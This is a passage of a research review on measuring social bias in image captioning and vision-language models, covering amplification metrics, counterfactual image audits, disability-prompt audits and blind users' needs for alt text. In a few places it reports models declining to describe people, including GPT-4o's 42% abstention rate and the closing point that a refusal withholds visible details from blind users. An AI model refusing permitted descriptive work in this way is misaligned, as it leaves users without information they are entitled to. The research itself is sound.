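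They refitted the model on up to 1,000 random selections of the photographs to get a 95% confidence interval for $\gamma$. The interval excluded zero for 23 types of object when they compared men and women, and for 20 when they compared skin tones. These counts alone are weak evidence, because testing 500 types at this level could produce about 25 such results by chance.

VinVL mentioned ties less often when the largest person was a woman, and dresses less often when it was a man. In the example photographs, the women wearing ties are in the foreground, so VinVL mentions a tie on a man but omits one on a woman. The dresses in these photographs are worn by other people in the background, so omitting them may be reasonable. The regression can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't record who is wearing what.

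The same study checked whether captions leave out people, using only photographs where people fill more than a tenth of the picture. VinVL's captions more often failed to mention people with darker skin than people with lighter skin, by about 1.1 percentage points (.0113 ± .0157). The interval runs from −0.4 to 2.7 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out a gap large enough to matter.

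The gap was smaller in the human captions (.0003) and the system labels (.0022). Wang and colleagues take this ordering as a hint that VinVL amplifies the harm, but the evidence is very weak because all three intervals overlap and include zero.

### Demeaning words

Human captions scored worse than VinVL's for demeaning language. Wang and colleagues counted words that WordNet or another list marks as offensive or judgmental. Many words have both harmless and offensive meanings, so the main estimate uses each word's most common meaning. The low end of the range in brackets counts only words whose meanings are all demeaning, and the high end counts words with at least one demeaning meaning. The team also counted four specific insults (calling women "girls", calling Black men "boys", calling Black people animals, and wrongly giving them weapons) and the use of "female" as a noun for a woman.

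| | System captions | Human captions |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning words, COCO | 0 (0–977) | 58 (13–2,492) |
| Demeaning words, Conceptual Captions | 28 (7–613) | 37 (11–662) |
| Four specific insults, COCO | 27 | 178 |
| "Female" as a noun, COCO | 0 | 33 |
| "Female" as a noun, Conceptual Captions | 2 | 9 |

Each COCO photograph has five human captions and only one from VinVL, so people had five times as many chances to write something demeaning. Dividing the human count of 178 by five gives about 36, much closer to VinVL's 27. Conceptual Captions has one human caption per image, and the difference there between 28 and 37 could easily be chance.

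VinVL probably does better because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, its captions are less varied, so they are less likely to include an insult. The count also includes harmless captions, such as one flagged in Conceptual Captions that describes a "crazy clown", which isn't insulting if the picture shows a clown.

The main paper covers only two of the five types, stereotyping and demeaning. The other three, which are denying people the chance to identify themselves, reifying groups and erasing them, are in the supplement because their measures resemble earlier ones for image tagging. The types also overlap. Wang and colleagues count the failure to mention people as demeaning because it dehumanises them, but it could just as well count as erasing. Katzman and colleagues found the same overlap in image tagging, where any of the common ways of measuring could apply to several types of harm.

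Overall, Wang and colleagues found no particularly surprising harms. They caution that COCO and Conceptual Captions may lack the scenes in which such harms would appear.

### Stereotypes in the rest of the sentence

Word lists miss stereotypes that come from combinations of ordinary words. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) therefore measured how much a whole caption reveals about a person's gender. They masked words such as "woman" and "his", then trained a classifier to predict the gender label from the remaining words. If captions described men and women alike, the classifier would do no better than chance.

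Each correct guess adds the classifier's confidence to the score, and each wrong guess adds nothing. The table applies this to four invented photographs and lists the confidence after each guess.

| Label | System caption | Guess | Adds | Human caption | Guess | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | A ___ holding an umbrella | Woman, 0.9 | 0.9 | A ___ crossing a wet street | Woman, 0.6 | 0.6 |
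| Man | A ___ riding a skateboard | Man, 0.8 | 0.8 | A ___ jumping off a low wall | Man, 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Woman | A ___ sitting at a table | Man, 0.6 | 0 | A ___ reading a menu | Man, 0.6 | 0 |
| Man | A ___ talking on a phone | Man, 0.6 | 0.6 | A ___ waiting outside a shop | Woman, 0.6 | 0 |

The system captions score 2.3/4, or 57.5 on a scale of 100, and the human captions score 1.3/4, or 32.5. The difference is the amplification score, called LIC:

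$$\text{LIC}=\text{LIC}_M-\text{LIC}_D = 57.5-32.5=25,$$

where $M$ stands for the model and $D$ for the human captions in the dataset. A positive LIC means that the system captions give away more about gender than the human ones.

On real COCO captions the differences were smaller. The human captions scored between 38 and 40, and those of nine captioning systems scored between 43 and 51. Equalizer had the highest LIC, 11.8, compared with 7.2 for the same system without its penalties. It cut gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7%, but its captions became more stereotyped, which a check of only words like "man" and "woman" would have missed. Hirota and colleagues suggest that once Equalizer has predicted a gender, it tends to add words associated with that gender even when the picture doesn't support them.

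They measured skin tone in the same way. The systems' captions revealed less about skin tone than about gender, but all nine systems still scored higher than the human captions.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret. Hirota and colleagues give 25 as the score of an unbiased system, because random guesses are right half the time and should have a confidence of 0.5. But classifiers are often overconfident, and one that guessed at random with a confidence of 0.8 would score 40, about the same as the human captions. The difference between the scores for the system's captions and the human captions is safer to rely on, although it also grows if the classifier is just more confident about the system's captions.

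LIC scores also depend on which language model turns the captions into numbers for the classifier. With a version of BERT adapted to the task, the weakest captioning system scored −0.8 instead of 3.7, and two others came close to zero. Equalizer was the worst with every language model, so the ranking is more reliable than the claim that every system amplifies gender bias.

Human writers also use a wider vocabulary, which gives the classifier more clues. To compensate, Hirota and colleagues replace every word that the system never uses with a blank. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, object that this can delete the stereotype. If a system never uses "tire" or "diaper", captions about changing a tire and changing a diaper become identical. When they instead substituted the most similar word from the system's vocabulary, the measured bias of the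 human captions rose by 4–6%. LIC subtracts the human captions' bias from the system's, so blanking words out probably overstates amplification somewhat.

LIC also gives the same kind of number for two faults that need different remedies. If captions mention women with knives too often, the system may be adding knives to pictures of women or calling people with knives women. Nair and colleagues built a measure that separates the two directions and applied it to 13 systems. Compared with human captions, gender influenced the choice of objects less in all 13 systems, while objects influenced the choice of gender more in eight. This suggests that the main fault in these systems was still guessing gender from the surroundings, as in 2018. The measure involves rough approximations, though, such as treating the probability of a whole sentence as that of its main object.

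Neither measure distinguishes true details from false ones. A caption that correctly mentions a woman's dress still helps the classifier and raises the score. A system could lower its LIC by never mentioning ties or dresses, but its captions would be less useful.

### Human captions as the standard

LIC uses human captions as its baseline, and many error rates use them as ground truth. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) applies these measures to longer captions. It compares COCO's human captions, about 11 words long, with captions of about 166 words that GPT-4 Vision wrote for the same photographs. The long captions mentioned 62% of the objects, compared with 43% for the human ones. But they scored 17.4 on LIC and got gender wrong 2.5% of the time, and 21% of them mentioned at least one object that wasn't there.

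The human captions scored exactly zero on all three. Their LIC score is zero by definition, since it compares the human captions with themselves. For the errors, a perfect score over thousands of captions by crowd workers is hard to believe, and probably means that the correct answers came partly from those captions. A measure that doesn't need human captions to be right gives better evidence against the long captions. For each type of object, Hirota and colleagues compared how often captions mentioned it in photographs of men and of women. The average gap was 7 percentage points in the human captions and 25 in the long ones.

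A short reference can also make correct details look like errors. *Describe Anything* (2025), a paper on a model that describes selected parts of images and videos, reports that the model lost points on one test for correctly describing changes in a person's gestures and expression, because the reference caption didn't mention them and the model used as a judge had no access to the video. People may even prefer machine captions to the reference. In a study of 5,000 images for *MONET* (2026), a collection for training image generators, raters preferred long captions from Google's Gemini to the original ones, although they were told to watch for invented details.

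The opposite problem arises when people and systems make the same unsupported guess, as with the snowboarder. Many photographs don't make a person's gender clear. According to *BioPro* (2025), a study of how to reduce gender bias in captions, 3,410 of the labelled COCO photographs are marked "unsure" for gender, often because the person is partly hidden or facing away.

Human captions can also contain the difference that an audit is looking for. Zhao and colleagues matched photographs of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people that were otherwise as similar as possible, and kept the 876 best-matched photographs. An image classifier could not tell the two groups apart when the people were covered up. A text classifier given the human captions scored 69 on the same task, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Given captions from six systems, it scored between 52 and 56. An audit that used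 the human captions as the standard would have missed this difference or, worse, counted the systems' more even treatment as an error.

The score of 69 is partly due to explicit racial terms, which the researchers left in for this test. In another test, they removed those terms and used only the 100 most common remaining words. The human captions scored 62 and the systems' captions between 63 and 68, so the systems' captions no longer looked more even-handed. The differences in wording could be trivial. In one system's captions, "road" was more strongly associated with people with darker skin than "street" was, although the scenes looked much the same.

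## The same scene with a different person: paired-image and paired-prompt audits

Researchers can match existing photographs of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but two real photographs always differ in more than the person. A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as the perceived gender of the person shown. If a model describes the two differently, the auditor can attribute the difference to that attribute. Image generators and editors have made such pairs easy to produce, but auditors who use these tools are relying on one model to test another.

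### Why ordinary photographs mislead

The classic example comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied a collection of pictures labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking, but a model trained on the collection identified the cook as a man only 16% of the time. It had apparently learned to treat the kitchen as evidence of the cook's gender.

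The same correlation can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model calls people "caring" in 60% of kitchen photographs and 20% of all others, regardless of who is in them. If 30% of the women in the test set are in kitchens and 10% of the men, the model calls 32% of the women caring and 24% of the men. The auditor would measure an 8-point gender gap even though gender has no effect on the model's output.

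Write $o$ for the output and $b$ for everything in the picture apart from the person's gender. An audit of ordinary photographs measures

$$\sum_b p(o\mid \text{woman},b)\,p(b\mid\text{woman})-\sum_b p(o\mid \text{man},b)\,p(b\mid\text{man}).$$

An audit with counterfactual pairs shows both people in the same scenes, so it measures

$$\sum_b \big[p(o\mid \text{woman},b)-p(o\mid \text{man},b)\big]\,p(b).$$

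In the kitchen example the bracket is zero for every scene, and the 8-point gap disappears.

The standard test sets have this problem too. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) examined four photo collections that researchers use to measure gender bias. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each photo guessed the person's gender correctly 71–81% of the time, where chance is 50%. The team then asked vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and compared how often they answered yes for men and for women. Slightly blurring the backgrounds of COCO photos changed this gap by 175% for one model and by 6% for another.

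Percentages like these can exaggerate small changes, since a one-point gap that moves by 1.75 points has changed by 175%. The effect on rankings is more worrying, because in one collection, blacking out some of the objects moved a model from least biased to second most biased. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing such sensitivity figures next to every bias score. They chose not to edit the photographs with generative models, because those models have their own biases.

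### Parallel images from a generator

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of 200 images that shows each of 50 everyday scenes with a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Fraser and Kiritchenko had the image generator Midjourney draw a person in a scene, then asked it for variations until they had all four people in nearly the same picture. They checked the results by eye. In twenty scenes the person's job is ambiguous, such as someone in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. Another twenty show daily life, and ten could look criminal to a suspicious viewer, such as a person opening a window.

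Under the audit's standard, an unbiased model can either reply that the picture doesn't settle the question or use a clue in the scene to give the same answer for all four people. For example, if the people are wearing scrubs, the model can call all four doctors, but it shows bias if it calls only the men doctors.

All four models tested, open systems from 2023, chose the male-dominated job more often for men than for women. Three rated white people as higher in status, and the difference was statistically significant for two. Fraser and Kiritchenko found no difference by race when they asked the models directly whether someone was, for example, a burglar or a home-owner, but differences appeared when the models wrote stories and descriptions for the same ten pictures. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models associated the Black man with crime, and none did so for the white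 woman. One model added guns to its descriptions of Black people in two scenes.

The stories are weaker evidence than the questions about jobs. Only three of the ten scenes produced a clear bias against Black people, and one model described only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. Each scene has one image per group, so a stray detail could cause such a result, and the audit can't establish that skin colour was the cause. Fraser and Kiritchenko reply that a model whose bias grows because of trivial details is also a problem, which is true for the people who use the model.

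It is also unclear what a fair story would be. One model gave a Black runner a childhood in a low-income neighbourhood and a white runner a private school. Fraser and Kiritchenko think what counts as fair depends on what the model is for. They do not conclude that the stories should be interchangeable, because ignoring race can also mean ignoring discrimination.

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, applied the same idea to 171,000 images of people at work, which Stable Diffusion had generated in sets of 10 to 30. Within a set, the images differ in two of three attributes: race, gender and physical characteristics such as age or body type. The study collected 57 million answers, mostly from five open models, with a smaller sample from GPT-4o. An automatic tool called Perspective scored each answer for toxicity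 from 0 to 1. For each set $c$ of images, the main measure is

$$\text{MaxToxicity}_c=\max_{a}\,t_{c,a}-\min_{a}\,t_{c,a},$$

where $t_{c,a}$ is the score of the answer about the person with attributes $a$. If the worst answer in a set scores 0.45 and the mildest 0.05, MaxToxicity is 0.40.

This measure is zero only when every answer scores the same, so ordinary randomness raises it. It also grows with the size of the set. If every group's scores followed the same bell curve, the expected gap would be about a third larger in a set of 30 than in a set of 10. The sets that vary race and physical characteristics usually scored highest on this measure, probably in part because they have 30 images each.

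The breakdown by group is more convincing. Howard and colleagues looked at which person received the most toxic answer in the sets with the largest gaps. In the sets that vary race and gender, a Black person received it 40–50% of the time, although Black people appear in a sixth of those images. In the sets that vary gender and physical characteristics, an obese person received it 60–80% of the time, although obese people appear in a fifth of the images. The models also gave obese people lower ratings for job performance, while ratings hardly differed by race or gender.

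Some of this bias probably comes from the language models inside these systems. When Howard and colleagues replaced each picture with a sentence naming the person's attributes and occupation, the toxicity gaps of each language model correlated with those of the vision-language model built on it, at 0.50 to 0.77. The open models again wrote their most toxic answers about Black people when shown 4,934 real photographs, so the generated images can't be the whole explanation.

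### A different face in the same photograph

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, started instead with 48 real photographs, eight each of CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers. They used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five racial categories and two genders. They instructed it to edit only the face, with small adjustments to hair where necessary, and to leave clothing, pose, background, expression and age unchanged. The resulting 480 images form a set called FOCUS.

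The team tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B on three tasks. In the first, the model saw two versions of a photograph and chose which person earned more, which was better educated or which it would rather approach for directions. In the second, it chose a salary bracket or education level for a single picture. In the third, it read a short biography, looked at the picture and recommended a salary.

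The forced choices produced the most extreme results. The models generally picked men as the higher earners, and they picked almost every other group over Black women. For Gemini, the preferred group won 93% of the income comparisons on average. In 79% of the possible pairings of groups, one group won more than nine times out of ten. The models favoured women when the question was about asking for directions. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

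These results overstate the bias. In the prompt, Chen and colleagues told the model that the study was about stereotypes and asked it to approximate how people in society might judge by appearance, even where such judgments are socially undesirable. A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows the instruction will therefore look biased. Forcing a choice also makes a model with only a slight leaning pick the same option almost every time. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings and got almost identical results, but they changed only how the prompt described the relation between the two pictures.

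The single-picture questions don't ask for stereotypes, but the models still placed men in higher salary brackets than women, by amounts that varied by model. For education, GPT-5 and Llama favoured women and Qwen favoured men. DeepSeek's results were uninformative because it gave nearly the same answer to everything.

To see what holding the scene fixed changes, Chen and colleagues put the same questions to Gemini about VisBias, a collection of ordinary photographs in which the context varies. They compared the answers for each group with the answers for everyone, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

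$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p_g+p).$$

$p_g$ is the distribution of answers for group $g$, $p$ is the distribution for everyone, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The result is zero if the group gets the same mix of answers as everyone else. The table uses the same units as Chen and colleagues.

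| Group | Salary, ordinary photographs | Salary, face-only edits | Education, ordinary photographs | Education, face-only edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

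With the scene fixed, the salary differences shrink for every group and almost vanish for Middle Eastern people. This suggests that much of the gap in ordinary photographs comes from clothes, surroundings and other context. The education differences shrink for women, men, White people and Asian people but grow for the other three groups, so context can also hide a disparity. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two collections differ in the photographs themselves as well as in how much of the scene is controlled.

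Of the three tasks, recommending a salary is the closest to a real decision, and it gives only weak evidence of bias in the stronger models. Chen and colleagues tested for effects of race, gender and their interaction in each of six occupations, for a total of 18 significance tests per model. For GPT-5, one of the 18 fell below the 5% threshold, about as many as chance would produce. Gemini had six significant results, and Llama showed a significant effect of race in all six occupations. Chen and colleagues point out that effects can cancel out when they change direction between occupations, but that doesn't explain GPT-5's weak results within single occupations. A model that answers almost unanimously when asked who looks richer may hardly use the face when it also has a biography.

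### What else an edit changes

A perfect counterfactual is hard even to define. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, a 2026 paper on edited faces, requires everything to stay the same except the sensitive attribute and whatever that attribute causes. So a beard may appear when an editing model turns a woman into a man. It is less clear whether hair length and make-up should change, and in practice that depends on what the model learned from its training pictures.

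Editors also make changes that nobody requested. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks for this by marking the region that should change and measuring where the pixels changed. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on FOCUS and found that the edits stayed mostly on the face, with an average change of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it.

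But a pixel check can't detect that the new face looks older or friendlier. The expression changed in 12% of the FOCUS images, despite an instruction in the prompt not to change it. Leaving those images out had little effect on the answers about asking for directions. Chen and colleagues also mention perceived age as a possible side effect but didn't measure it, and age could easily affect the answers to a question about salary.

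Editing only the face can also put a woman's face on a man's body. The gender gaps in the salary and education answers were about a third larger in images with such a mismatch than in those without. Both sets showed gaps, so the mismatch probably inflates them rather than causing them.

The choice of image editor can also change the result. Chen and colleagues repeated the single-picture questions on 12 of the photographs with a second editor, from OpenAI. Gemini gave the higher salary to the same gender under both editors in only half of the occupations, no better than chance, while GPT-5 did so in all of them. Small gaps measured with a single editor are therefore weak evidence, especially about which group a model favours.

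Edited faces may also be too easy to classify. In a check of some of the FOCUS images, GPT-4o recognised the intended race 98% of the time. Real people are more ambiguous, and crowd workers often disagreed about the ethnicity of people in Conceptual Captions. An image editor that must make race obvious will tend to produce typical faces, and a model may react more strongly to those than to a photograph of an average person. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that PAIRS also relies on stereotypical cues.

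Some critics reject the idea of switching someone's race. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that race isn't a separable feature, because a person of another race would have led a different life. Howard and colleagues agree about people but reply that their study manipulates images, which have no life history. The reply is good but limited in scope, because the pairs measure only how a model reacts to visible markers such as skin colour.

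The reply limits what the results mean, though. In ordinary photographs, clothing, neighbourhoods and religious dress are also signs of group membership, and a model can treat people worse because of them. A face-only audit deliberately removes these signs. This makes it better for testing whether the face matters, but worse for testing whether members of these groups get worse descriptions, which is what a user of the system would notice.

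### The same picture with a disability in the prompt

An auditor can avoid editing images by changing only the prompt. Panda, Yadav and Malviya did this with the 200 PAIRS images in *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They gave each of 15 models every image once with the neutral prompt "Describe the person in the image." They then gave it each image nine more times, adding "considering they may have a" and one of nine kinds of disability, such as hearing impairments or learning disorders. This produced 2,000 descriptions per model and 1,800 pairs of a neutral answer and a disability answer.

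Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the two answers in each pair and recorded whether the disability answer added unsupported inferences, used stereotypes of struggle or inspiration, or described the person in pitying terms. It also recorded abstentions, where a model fully or partly declined to describe the person.

Unsupported inference was by far the most common of the three faults. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, made such inferences in 94% of the pairs. In one example, it interpreted a man's steady stance and focused gaze as signs of heightened spatial awareness due to impaired vision. GPT-4o made unsupported inferences in under 3% of the pairs, but it abstained in 42%. Abstention doesn't fully account for its low rate, which would be at most about 5% even with abstentions excluded. Stereotypes reached at most 10% and pity 14%, both for Aya Vision, an open model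 from Cohere.

The answers also became longer for most models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4 wrote noticeably more in over 95% of the pairs. GPT-4o's answers became shorter on average, presumably because it so often declined. In an extreme case, Grok-4 described a woman reading in a library in 94 words after the neutral prompt and in 929 after the prompt about mental health. The longer description discusses anxiety, depression, autism and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and mentions her neat stack of books as a possible symptom.

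Grok-4 also wrote that it was speculating because the query asked it to consider mental health. The main weakness of the design is that the prompt tells the model to take a disability into account, although none of the pictures was made to show one. A model that follows the prompt can do little but speculate, so part of the measured shift results from the instruction.

Panda and colleagues include no control prompt to help separate bias from a general tendency to follow the prompt's suggestion. Auditors could ask for a description "considering they may be a chess player" and count the unsupported inferences in the same way. If Gemma inferred a strategic mind from the same steady stance, its 94% would reflect that general tendency.

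They partly answer this by arguing that real users mention disabilities and that a model should describe a person consistently when that happens. They also dropped the rule that a description should mention disability only if it is relevant, since their own prompts bring the subject up, and they tell the judge that mentioning a disability isn't bias in itself. The judge therefore shouldn't penalize a model for writing "there is no visible sign of a hearing impairment", but it still marks down a model that does what the prompt seems to request.

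Comparisons between the disability prompts are more reliable, because the request is worded the same way each time. Averaged over the models, unsupported inference ranged from 23% for genetic and developmental disorders to 73% for sensory processing and cognitive disorders. Part of that range comes from abstentions, which were most common for the genetic and developmental prompts, at 23%. The stereotypes and pity are also harder to attribute to the prompt, which asks the model to consider a disability but not to call the person inspiring. Among the people shown, the models speculated most about white men and least about Black women.

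### A judge that reads only text

The judge never saw the pictures. It treated the neutral answer as the facts and checked whether the disability answer went beyond it. If the neutral answer omitted a pair of glasses and the disability answer correctly mentioned them, the judge could not confirm they were there. If both answers contained the same invention, the comparison gave no basis for flagging it. Panda and colleagues reply that they measure drift from one answer to the other, not visual accuracy. This describes the method fairly, but it doesn't support their broader claim that the models go beyond the visible evidence, except where the inference concerns something no picture could show, such as a person's inner struggles.

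Neutral answers are also a poor baseline because they contain plenty of interpretation. Qwen2.5-VL's neutral answer about one Black woman describes her as having "a confident and poised demeanor", while its answer after the mobility prompt describes only her hair, clothes and surroundings. A separate word-based measure of sentiment counts this as a deterioration, although the second answer is more factual. The paper also reports GPT-4o's rate of sentiment deterioration inconsistently, as 86% in one place and 29% in another.

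The judge's instructions also label one answer as neutral and the other as possibly containing references to disability, then tell it to look for faults only in the second. A language model with those instructions may report faults that aren't there. Giving it two neutral answers to the same picture, one labeled as the disability answer, would show how often this happens.

Panda and colleagues did compare the judge with people. Two annotators rated 120 responses from five open models. On unsupported inference, the judge agreed with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

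$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $\kappa$ was 0.72, which implies that chance alone would have given about 64% agreement. The two people agreed with each other somewhat better, at 0.81.

This is good agreement, but the check covered little of the audit. All 120 responses concerned vision impairment, one of the nine categories, and none came from GPT-4o or another closed model. The annotators followed the same instructions as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the rules much as people do, but it doesn't test whether the rules are right. According to the paper's abstract, the validation was done by annotators with "lived experience of disability", but the two annotators are described only as a person who had worked with accessibility technologies and a sighted language-technology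 practitioner.

An error rate of about one in ten is too small to explain the gap between 94% and 3%, but it makes the middle of the ranking meaningless, since seven of the 15 models scored between 37% and 45%. Howard and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to pick out stereotypical words from lists of words that models used unusually often for a group. A manual check confirmed 82% of its picks but doesn't show how many stereotypes it missed. Its picks included "dreadlocks" and "braids", which may simply describe the picture.

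### One sentence of instruction

Panda and colleagues then extended the disability prompt with a one-sentence instruction to give a factual and neutral description without assumptions, stereotypes or character judgments. The table gives the results for some of the models.

| Model | Unsupported inference before | After | Abstention before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 94.3% | 31.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
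| Aya Vision (open version) | 75.3% | 11.6% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.8% | 11.9% | 34.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4 | 36.8% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 40.9% |

Stereotypes and pity fell to almost zero in every model. The GPT-4o mini results are best ignored because their row is nearly identical to GPT-4o's and looks like a copying error.

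The size of the improvement supports the view that many of the models had been following an ambiguous request. A single sentence took Grok-4 from 37% to 1%, so the model could evidently describe the person plainly all along. But Gemma still speculated in about a third of the pairs after an explicit instruction not to, which is the audit's strongest evidence of a fault that can't be attributed to the prompt.

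The researchers also retrained two small models on COCO photographs of single people. Whenever the judge found fault with a disability answer, they trained the model to prefer the neutral answer. They report that this produced larger and more stable improvements than the extra sentence did. Because the same judge's verdicts were used to select the training examples, some improvement in that judge's scores is to be expected. The training could also teach a model to ignore any mention of disability, which would be unhelpful to someone who asks whether their hearing aid is visible in a photograph.

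## Models that decline to describe people: blind users and auditors

Some omissions in machine-written descriptions are deliberate. Companies that generate alt text have to decide whether to mention a person's race, gender or disability. Naming such a trait can misdescribe the person, but omitting it withholds from blind users something sighted people can see. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) examines this conflict by comparing Facebook's rules with those of two American museums.

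To build its first list of concepts, Facebook had 30 people mark the most prominent things in 200,000 photographs and took the 200 most frequent. It then removed 103 of them, including every word for gender and vague adjectives such as "young", but kept "baby", "beard" and "jewelry". The software mentioned a concept only when its confidence reached about 80%, or as high as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. Facebook worried that blind users might make embarrassing comments based on a wrong tag because they couldn't see the mistake.

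The resulting descriptions were low-risk but uninformative. For a famous photograph of John F. Kennedy in his car in Dallas moments before his assassination, the software generated "Ten people, car." By 2021 the list had grown to 1,200 concepts, but Facebook hadn't said whether its rules on gender and race had changed.

The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York follows the opposite principle, which is to describe whatever a sighted visitor can see. Under its guidelines, descriptions should include skin tone where it is clearly visible, gender where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", and physical disabilities. Museum staff can make these judgments because they describe works one at a time. The other museum in the comparison, the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago, had about 2,500 works, while Facebook's users uploaded about 350 million pictures a day.

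More accurate software would resolve only part of the conflict. Hanley and colleagues point out that race and gender have no fixed boundaries and that no model, however accurate, can reliably infer them from a photograph. Other details are easy to define and recognise, such as a wheelchair, but may be irrelevant to the picture. Mentioning the wheelchair in every picture of its user may draw attention to the disability when the picture is about a birthday.

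A popular compromise is to describe only what is visible, such as "long hair" instead of "woman", and let blind users draw their own conclusions. Hanley and colleagues find this attractive but incomplete, because the company still chooses which cues to mention. If a description contains only "person" and "red nail polish", the nail polish will seem like a statement about gender. Visible features aren't entirely neutral either. People notice skin tone or eye shape partly because societies have sorted people by them.

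### What blind users asked for

Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *It's Complicated*, interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. These participants relied on image descriptions but belonged to groups that software often misdescribes, so they had reason both to want people described and to worry about errors.

All 25 interviewees wanted describers who know a person to use the terms that person uses for themselves. For strangers, 24 preferred concrete visual details to identity labels, for example "a person with darker skin" rather than a guess at race. This supports the compromise, but some interviewees saw limits to it. One asked what "medium skin tone" is supposed to mean to someone who has never perceived colour. Two thought that sighted describers who make assumptions about identity should share them.

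The interviewees didn't want these details in every description, and some feared that constant mentions would give appearance more weight than it has for sighted people. Nineteen wanted them when race, gender or disability was the topic of conversation. One man said that an activist had accused him during an online argument of talking to her in a typically male way, when he hadn't known she was a woman. Others wanted to know whether the person in a hair product advertisement had hair like theirs. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) also found, in an earlier study of 28 blind and low-vision people, that preferences depend on where a picture appears, which is a problem for any fixed list of permitted words.

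Bennett's interviewees were divided on whether AI should describe people's appearance. Six favoured releasing such features despite the errors, nine wanted companies to wait until they had dealt with the likely harms, and ten doubted AI was suitable for this at all. Twenty-four said people should control how AI describes them and be able to opt out. Bennett and colleagues recruited mainly through activist groups, so these numbers are weak evidence of what blind people in general think. The software of the time was also much weaker than today's.

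Users of newer tools sound more enthusiastic. The American Foundation for the Blind classed 54% of the comments it collected as enthusiastically positive, and one user valued doing things more anonymously, without a sighted helper. But a user who finds an app very useful for reading labels on cans may still not want it to guess people's race.

### Checking a description without seeing the picture

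Blind users know that descriptions can be wrong. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, asked 26 blind people how they catch mistakes. Many first tested an app on things they already knew. One person used Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Another was told by an app that a package might be an ice pop, but felt it and recognised corn on the cob. A teacher had Be My AI read out the extension number of an office phone, dialled it, and reached the school counsellor instead. Comparing two apps sometimes only added to the confusion. In one case, they disagreed about whether an object in a room was a clock or a hat.

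Most of these checks depend on touching the object, hearing it or knowing the place, so they are little help with a stranger's face in a photograph. A user can still ask a sighted person or try a second app, but two apps may share a bias, especially if they use the same model. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of Be My AI users, found that the app sometimes got a person's age or gender wrong and sometimes invented details.

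Chat apps at least let users object to a description, though the app may not correct it. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed a blind person who had sent Be My AI a photo from a nature trail. The app described their white cane as a "hiking pole", and kept calling it that when they asked whether it might be a white cane. The error removed the sign of blindness from the person's own picture, and they caught it only because they knew what they had been holding.

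Users disagreed about whether apps should also report how confident they are. An app had labelled one user's cat "rattlesnake", and that user would have liked to hear that it was only 10% sure. Others didn't want to spend time on the extra information, and one pointed out that an app can base its confidence only on its own measurements. Facebook had tried announcing a confidence level for each tag but stopped because users found it cumbersome.

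### Blurred faces and current rules

A refusal can omit more than a vague caption does. If a user asks what someone in a photo looks like and the model declines to answer, the response leaves out everything visible about that person's appearance.

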